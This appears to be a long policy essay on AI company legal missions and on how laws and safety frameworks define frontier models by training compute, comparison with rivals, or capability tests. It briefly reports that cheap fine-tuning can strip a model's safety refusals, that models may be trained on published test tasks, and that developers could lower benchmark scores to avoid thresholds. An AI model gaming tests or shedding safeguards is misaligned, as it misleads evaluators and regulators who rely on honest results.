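| Meta | Bring personal superintelligence to everyone | Ordinary corporation |
| Microsoft | Build "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control | Ordinary corporation |
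| xAI | Understand the universe | Former public benefit corporation, now part of SpaceX |
| Safe Superintelligence | Build a safe superintelligence and no other product | Aim set out in a founding statement |

Directors of an ordinary corporation can still spend heavily on safety, since courts seldom second-guess good-faith business decisions. They can also stop, since no stated purpose would prevent it. A company can also give up a legal purpose, as xAI did. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and it had dropped that status by the middle of 2024. It has since merged with the rocket company SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Such a change would be harder for OpenAI, because the nonprofit would have to approve any amendment to the mission and give California's attorney general notice first.

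### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against other interests. The general public can't sue, even if the company's purpose is to benefit humanity. According to SoftwareSeni's summary of the rule, shareholders need to own 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock to sue. The $2 million alternative applies only to companies listed on a stock exchange.

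This makes a large difference. At the valuation of $852 billion that investors gave OpenAI in 2026, the shareholders who sued would need stock worth

0.02 × $852 billion ≈ $17 billion

Because Anthropic is listed, owning $2 million of its shares is enough to sue over its mission. A campaign group with a few wealthy supporters could buy that much, but it would probably lose in court, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Any damages would go to Anthropic, since the shareholders would be suing on its behalf. People harmed by a model would need to sue on some other ground, such as negligence.

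State attorneys general also oversee OpenAI because a charity controls it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and can act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties. California's attorney general can take disputes under the state's memorandum with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco. Only the state and OpenAI are parties to that agreement, so members of the public can do little except write to the attorney general. No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general has the same role there.

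People who think the missions constrain directors can cite these powers, the two delays Kolter described and the Trust's right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said that OpenAI's new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Sceptics can argue that the companies mostly judge themselves. Ebrahim notes that a public benefit corporation's board decides how to weigh the competing interests and what to report about the harm the company causes. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security issues", the phrase that determines when its strictest duty applies. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, says that for directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

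The sceptics have the stronger argument when directors want to press ahead. A board that released a dangerous model could usually give some explanation of how it would benefit humanity, and few people would be entitled to challenge that explanation. The missions are more useful to directors who want to hold back. If shareholders complained about a costly delay, the board could cite a legal purpose that permits the delay or, in OpenAI's case, a duty that forbids directors to consider the cost.

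Legal protection may not be enough for a cautious board, however. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they had undisputed authority to do so and did not answer to shareholders. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so it did not directly test the mission. Still, a legal scholar whose paper Fortune (2026) described argues that the attempt left OpenAI with fewer safety-minded people and that the 2025 restructuring constrains those in charge no more tightly than the old structure did.

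## Frontier models defined by training compute

The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic largely decide how much caution their missions require. Legislators who wanted to impose duties that did not depend on directors' judgement needed a criterion for when those duties apply that outsiders could check. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all chose training compute.

### Why lawmakers count operations

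Regulators can't thoroughly test every AI model for safety, and if they wait until a dangerous one is on sale, it may be too late. They need an easy way to pick out the few models worth examining, preferably before release. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best first filter available.

The argument for defining frontier models by training compute starts from scaling laws, which link more compute to smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. People also rely more on capable models, so the models' mistakes have larger effects.

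Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, so a rule based on compute can require them to protect a model from theft during training. Test results aren't available until there is a model to test, and user numbers aren't available until after release.

Compute is also hard to manipulate. If the law relied on a benchmark score, a developer might lower its model's score without making the model much less capable. Using less compute, by contrast, produces a weaker model if the design and training method stay the same. Companies that rent out chips can also check a developer's reported compute against their own records without seeing the model's design or training data.

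High thresholds also exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed cheap chips and left out the cost of staff and experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on a single run.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's risk. It only roughly predicts the model's errors, which only roughly predict its abilities. Abilities are in turn an imperfect guide to risk, which also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well society is prepared. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge these limits and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it to decide which models to examine more closely, and then use tests of those models to decide which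 safeguards are necessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full assessment of the ecological risk.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also gives convenience as lawmakers' main reason for using compute, which lets them identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, if imperfectly. That is a strong case for requiring developers to notify a regulator and test their models, since wrongly including a harmless model burdens its developer fairly little, but a weaker one for requiring expensive safeguards. The argument also doesn't apply to harms that don't depend on a model's scale, such as biased hiring or copyright infringement, which Heim and Koessler would leave to other rules.

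### Working out the number

The formula C ≈ 6ND can be applied to real models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

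Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and South Korea. DeepSeek-V3 is below both thresholds but well above 10^23, the figure the European Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the formula takes the smaller number. Using the total would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold. The token count includes repeats, so text that a developer uses twice counts twice.

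A second method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another. One A100, a chip made by Nvidia, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which Heim and Koessler multiply out to 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 of these chips for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

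10,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This run falls just short of 10^25. At 42% utilisation it would pass the threshold, so an honest disagreement about two percentage points could determine whether the model has extra legal duties. Heim and Koessler think the exact method isn't critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, which makes small errors unimportant. That is true of the leading models, which exceed the threshold by a wide margin, but a developer near it can use both methods and see whether they agree. The hardware method also suits a cloud company, which knows how many chips its customer rented and for how long but may not know the size of the model.

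Neither formula specifies whether to count only pre-training, the long first run on general data, or also later stages such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with a score. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws they rely on describe that stage and fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. Many firms also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring the compute again each time would be a burden.

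The argument about size is weaker now, because developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning than they did in early 2024. Counting the later stages solves only part of the problem, though. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If a developer uses 1% more compute to get a gain equivalent to five times the training compute, the compute counted under the law rises by only 1%.

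A recital of the European Union's AI Act (an introductory paragraph that guides how courts read the law) counts fine-tuning before release toward a model's training compute, along with the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, objects that developers seldom use all of a synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep. Developers could count the whole dataset instead, but the total would then include compute that contributed nothing to the model.

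### How the European Union classifies models

The EU AI Act separately defines general-purpose models, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, and compute has a different role in each definition.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces a definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and it excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

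High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve.

The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on the Act that systemic risk is risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and can significantly affect the EU market. The effect may come from a model's wide reach, or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

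Training compute gives these definitions a quantity that developers can measure. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. It is then classified as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever that company is based.

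Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, in the same European Commission edition, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which could be before training starts. When it notifies the Commission, it may argue that this model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it is safe for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the company is told of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold.

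The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of registered users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. This power exists for models like DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with a third of the threshold compute. If designated, its provider could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

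Providers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models have systemic risk.

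These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to demand information, test models and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

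The day after enforcement began, the Commission described its new powers in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) but named no model that it had designated. A model above 10^25 has the extra duties without any decision by the Commission, but the lack of names makes it hard for outsiders to tell which models have them. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the announcement did not mention one.

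A separate designation that summer, which is easy to confuse with this one, was based on ChatGPT's number of users and not on the compute used to train its models. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission named ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

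### The 2025 guidelines

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model does not specify how wide a "wide range of distinct tasks" must be, so smaller developers were unsure whether they were covered. Under the working test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, to count as general-purpose a model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate text, speech, or images or video from a written description.

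The Commission had considered a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Raising it to 10^23 in the final version exempted many smaller models. The Commission chose 10^23 because that is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula, such a model would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines cite eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

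This test is only an indication, so a large model that can do little besides generate speech may not qualify, and a smaller model with broad abilities may. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Under the guidelines, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Otherwise, thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models would have to document models they had not built. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which by itself exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. A company that uses more than a third has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

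A modifier often cannot know how much compute the original developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, in this case, the modifier of a model with systemic risk compares its own compute with a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used about that much to train the whole of DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold, as the Commission intended. However, the threshold also misses small amounts of well-chosen training that can change a model's behaviour a great deal, for instance by removing its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

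### The dispute over 10^25

The European threshold began to look low almost as soon as the Act became law. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties began that August. Germany also pressed for a higher number, which would ease the burden on both countries' AI companies. A submission in the German lobby register called 10^25 "too blunt" because it covered too broad a range of models.

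The case for raising the threshold rests partly on the interests of French and German companies, but also on growing training compute and falling chip prices. The Act is concerned with models that match the most advanced ones, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated as those models use more compute. If the compute in leading runs grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and a threshold that initially caught only the leading models would then catch models trained with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about half as much in 2026, and smaller companies could afford to train models above the threshold.

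Algorithmic progress is an argument for lowering the threshold. According to a comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, many models have probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek showed that a developer can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but worsen the second. The same comment recommends adjusting the threshold over time and adding benchmarks and other indicators of capability, which the Act already allows.

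Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut it. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, which in principle lets older and weaker models out of the class without changing the threshold. However, this procedure handles one model at a time, and each provider remains subject to the extra duties while it waits for an answer.

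The Commission has moved slowly on the compute threshold. It planned to brief national governments in September 2025, and in October its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies on the regulation of general-purpose models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the threshold was one of their subjects. An internal note from early 2026 included a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The article attributes the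 10^25 figure to the technology of 2023.

EU legislators then amended the AI Act without changing the threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, brought long delays to the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit assessment. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's edition of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 still gives the threshold as 10^25.

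The Commission can change the threshold without another law. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. Under the Act's wording, a model far behind the leaders doesn't have high-impact capabilities, which is a good argument for a higher threshold. People who mainly fear what a model can do have a reason to oppose raising it, because a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 is no less dangerous after better models overtake it. A higher threshold would be safer if the Commission also showed that it was willing to designate capable models below it.

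### From an executive order to state laws in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, introduced a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Officials had no agreed way to test for such performance, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied compute thresholds to use in the meantime.

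The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins. Specialised biological models need far less compute than a chatbot, and the government worried that they could help someone design a pathogen. Companies with models above a threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters, which it defined by operations per second rather than by the total operations used to train a model.

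The order's approach was close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because developers whose models crossed the compute threshold mostly had to give the government information. The order did not stop anyone from releasing a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which ended the federal compute threshold.

California revived the 10^26-operation threshold in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model must be designed for general output, be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and have been trained on broad data with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A model can meet this definition without having shown any dangerous ability, but the duties the law places on developers concern catastrophic risk. The heaviest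 duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

California's threshold counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which closes a small gap. Almost all training now uses floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions, but developers could switch some of the work to integers (whole numbers). The European threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so on a literal reading this switch would lower the European count but not the Californian one.

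SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* likewise describes the total as cumulative. Suppose that a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning:

(8 × 10^25) + (3 × 10^25) = 1.1 × 10^26

Under California's approach, the model becomes a frontier model during the second stage of training, but it would not qualify under the rule that Heim and Koessler prefer, which counts only pre-training. California's approach is better for current models because a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by moving work from pre-training to a later stage.

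Counting computing power from later stages could have covered small firms that fine-tune a large open model. SB 53 avoids this by defining a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The definition also covers developers that have only begun training, whether or not they finish or release the model.

*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can change the compute threshold, which gives developers more certainty than the European system but makes the threshold harder to correct quickly.

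New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started with a narrower definition. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required more than 10^26 training operations and a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models that cost more than $5 million in compute to make by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a frontier model. Distillation is a problem for any compute threshold because the new model gains much of the older one's ability without repeating its training.

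Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. The amended act, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's basic definition of a frontier model, which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer can therefore do one calculation for both states. The amendment also dropped the $100 million condition, under which a training run of the same size would no longer have been covered once chip prices fell far enough.

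### South Korea and the thresholds compared

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor for safety incidents. A presidential decree under the act sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Exceeding it isn't sufficient for the duties to apply, because the decree also considers whether the system uses the most advanced technology and whether it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer above the threshold may therefore still be able to argue that it is exempt. An early draft of a Chinese AI law also used compute as one of several criteria for "critical AI", according to Heim and Koessler.

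| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Legal effect | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Cumulative training compute | Indicates that the basic duties on documentation and copyright apply | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning before release | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification, testing and security duties | The Commission, unless Parliament or the national governments object |
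| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Integer or floating-point operations in training | Reports to the federal government | The Secretary of Commerce, while the order was in force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original training and later material modifications | Transparency and incident reporting, with more duties for large developers | The state legislature |
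| New York, amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Original training and later material modifications | Safety and reporting duties from 2027, aimed at large developers | The state legislature |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | Cumulative training compute | Risk management and safety monitoring | The government, by amending the decree |

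## Frontier models defined by comparison or by testing

Some definitions of frontier models are based on ability instead of training compute, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A definition by comparison counts a model as frontier if it matches or beats the best rival models. A definition by testing counts a model as frontier if it can do a specific dangerous task, such as breaking into well-protected computers, regardless of how good its rivals are. The leading developers use both. They have agreed to a comparison that identifies which models deserve attention, and they run tests to decide what precautions those models need.

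### Better than which models?

The best-known definition by comparison comes from the commitments that companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI that can perform many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is almost the same.

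The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, at first required a frontier model to exceed the most advanced existing models, according to an early text preserved on Longterm Wiki. Read literally, a model that met this definition would stop meeting it on release, when it became an existing model itself. The Forum has since loosened the definition considerably. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", judged by ordinary benchmarks or by tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum made this definition broad on purpose, so that more organisations could take part in its work.

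A third version of the definition appears in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check AI developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would start with general-purpose AI that is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

These three similar wordings can classify the same model differently. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 only four general-purpose models exist and everyone accepts a single benchmark as the measure of capability. The names, dates and scores in this example are invented.

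| Model | Released | Score | Frontier under Seoul? | Under the Forum's wording? | Under the auditing proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | To the public, September 2025 | 60 | No | Yes | No |
| Birch | To selected partners only, October 2025 | 75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | To the public, June 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dogwood | To the public, November 2026 | 70 | No | Yes | No |

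The Seoul wording requires a model to match Cedar's 90, and only Cedar does. The Forum's wording requires other models to beat only Alder's 60, because Alder is the only model that has been widely available for a year. Alder also qualifies, because the wording compares it with *other* models of that age and there are none. The auditing proposal sets the minimum at the score of the best model of a year ago, which was Birch's 75. Dogwood doesn't qualify because it is more than a year behind, although it is the newest of the four. If the auditors ignored Birch because hardly anyone could use it, the minimum would fall to Alder's 60 and all four models would qualify.

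In June 2027, Cedar will have been on public sale for a year. If nothing else has changed by then, Alder, Birch and Dogwood will stop being frontier models under the Forum's wording.

Real models are harder to classify because they can rank differently on different tests. Claude Fable 5.2 did clearly better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with the standard software, but nobody would conclude from this that Astra isn't a frontier model. "Match" must therefore allow for some shortfall, or let a lead on one test make up for a deficit on another, but the Seoul text doesn't specify how much. It also doesn't specify whether "the most advanced models" include those that a company has built but not released. Developers can't know about their rivals' unreleased models, so they can only compare their own with public ones.

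Some of this vagueness is harmless. The Forum uses its definition to decide who may join, and a wrongly admitted member does little damage. Brundage and colleagues use theirs to decide whom to audit, and they limit the harm from a mistake by varying the depth of the audit. They recommend basic scrutiny for frontier AI generally, and a second level for the developers closest to the state of the art, with more confidential access and less reliance on the company's word. Vagueness matters more in the Seoul definition, because every promise in that document applies to frontier models only. A company that reads "match" strictly can decide that the commitments don't cover its second-best model.

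A definition that compares a model with other models never needs updating, unlike a compute threshold. But a company that starts training a model in January for release in June can't tell whether it will count as a frontier model, because that depends on what rivals release in the meantime. This uncertainty would be a serious defect in a law that imposes fines, which helps to explain why the EU supplemented its own comparison with a compute threshold.

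### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies took adequate precautions, and to publish a safety framework explaining the thresholds. The AGORA text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so outsiders were meant to be able to follow the result. The companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if no precaution would keep its risk low enough.

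*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites three company frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company names an ability in advance, tests its models for it, and tightens security and controls on use once a model has it.

The usual test for biological weapons measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. If 12 of 100 novices succeeded alone and 30 of 100 succeeded with the model (again, invented figures), the model would have raised the rate by 18 percentage points, or multiplied it by two and a half. The company would still have to decide whether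 that counts as "significant" help, because an experiment can't settle what the word means.

Companies revise their frameworks often. The table paraphrases the versions in force in late 2025, using the lower of OpenAI's two levels, "high".

| Ability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
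| Cyber | No fixed threshold, but a commitment to investigate whether models could greatly enhance or automate destructive attacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of exploitable flaws |
| AI research | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 |

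OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the consequences. To check OpenAI's, testers can set up a reasonably well-defended network, give the model a goal and watch whether it gets in. Google DeepMind's staff must also estimate who would use the model, what those people could have done without it and how much damage would follow. A model that automated attacks criminals already carry out cheaply might reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The consequences are what ultimately matter, but outsiders can more easily check whether a model can carry out an attack.

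Anthropic's entry has no fixed threshold for hacking, which looks odd beside the other two given that its Mythos models became the best-known example of dangerous hacking ability in 2026. A company without a fixed threshold can still test for hacking and restrict a model that worries it, but it hasn't said in advance which test result would require it to do so.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its "high" level. Models at its "critical" level, which could break into well-protected systems unaided, also need safeguards during development, because someone could steal them or the company could lose control of them before release.

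The thresholds for AI research also have a weakness, because each uses the company's own staff as its standard. Only Anthropic knows what its entry-level researchers do, and only Google knows what its teams cost. Managers can sensibly make these comparisons within their own laboratories, but two companies could build identical models and honestly reach different answers.

Testers also have to distinguish what a model can't do from what it has been trained to refuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is easy to undo when anyone can download the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200. A tester who mistook the model's refusals for inability would have wrongly placed it below a threshold.

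### Executive Order 14409 and its classified test

In June 2026 the US government adopted a capability threshold and kept it secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order focuses on hacking and does not cover biological weapons or automated AI research.

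Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, gave the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Apart from that test, the order does not define the term, and it mentions no amount of compute or comparison with other models.

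The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one, and it gives trusted partners an early chance to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

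The section ends by barring officials from interpreting it as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework, unlike the benchmarks and thresholds, is not classified, but the White House had still not published it on 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies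 from sharing models with foreign governments.

There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. A realistic test needs realistic targets, and probably working attacks on them so that examiners can grade the results. Publishing those would help the people the government is worried about. Developers could also train on published tasks, as ARC Prize suspects they did with its early puzzles, and a foreign intelligence service could use published scores to identify the models most worth stealing. Brundage and colleagues, who generally oppose secrecy, accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them.

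The law firm Ropes & Gray says that secrecy means developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and nobody outside government gets the chance to comment that usually comes with federal standards. It adds that a foreign company would have to give its model to an American intelligence agency for an evaluation the company couldn't see, and that the company's own government might not like this.

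*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that no qualified outsider can notice a mistake, because the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes keeping the test classified but having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as third parties. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The Federation also wants the government to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

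The case for secrecy covers the tasks, the attacks and the passing score. It doesn't cover the procedure: who may ask for a decision, how long it takes, whether a company can challenge it and how officials choose the partners. A hacker would gain nothing from reading those rules, and the government's decision not to classify the framework suggests that officials agree.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch.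 Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

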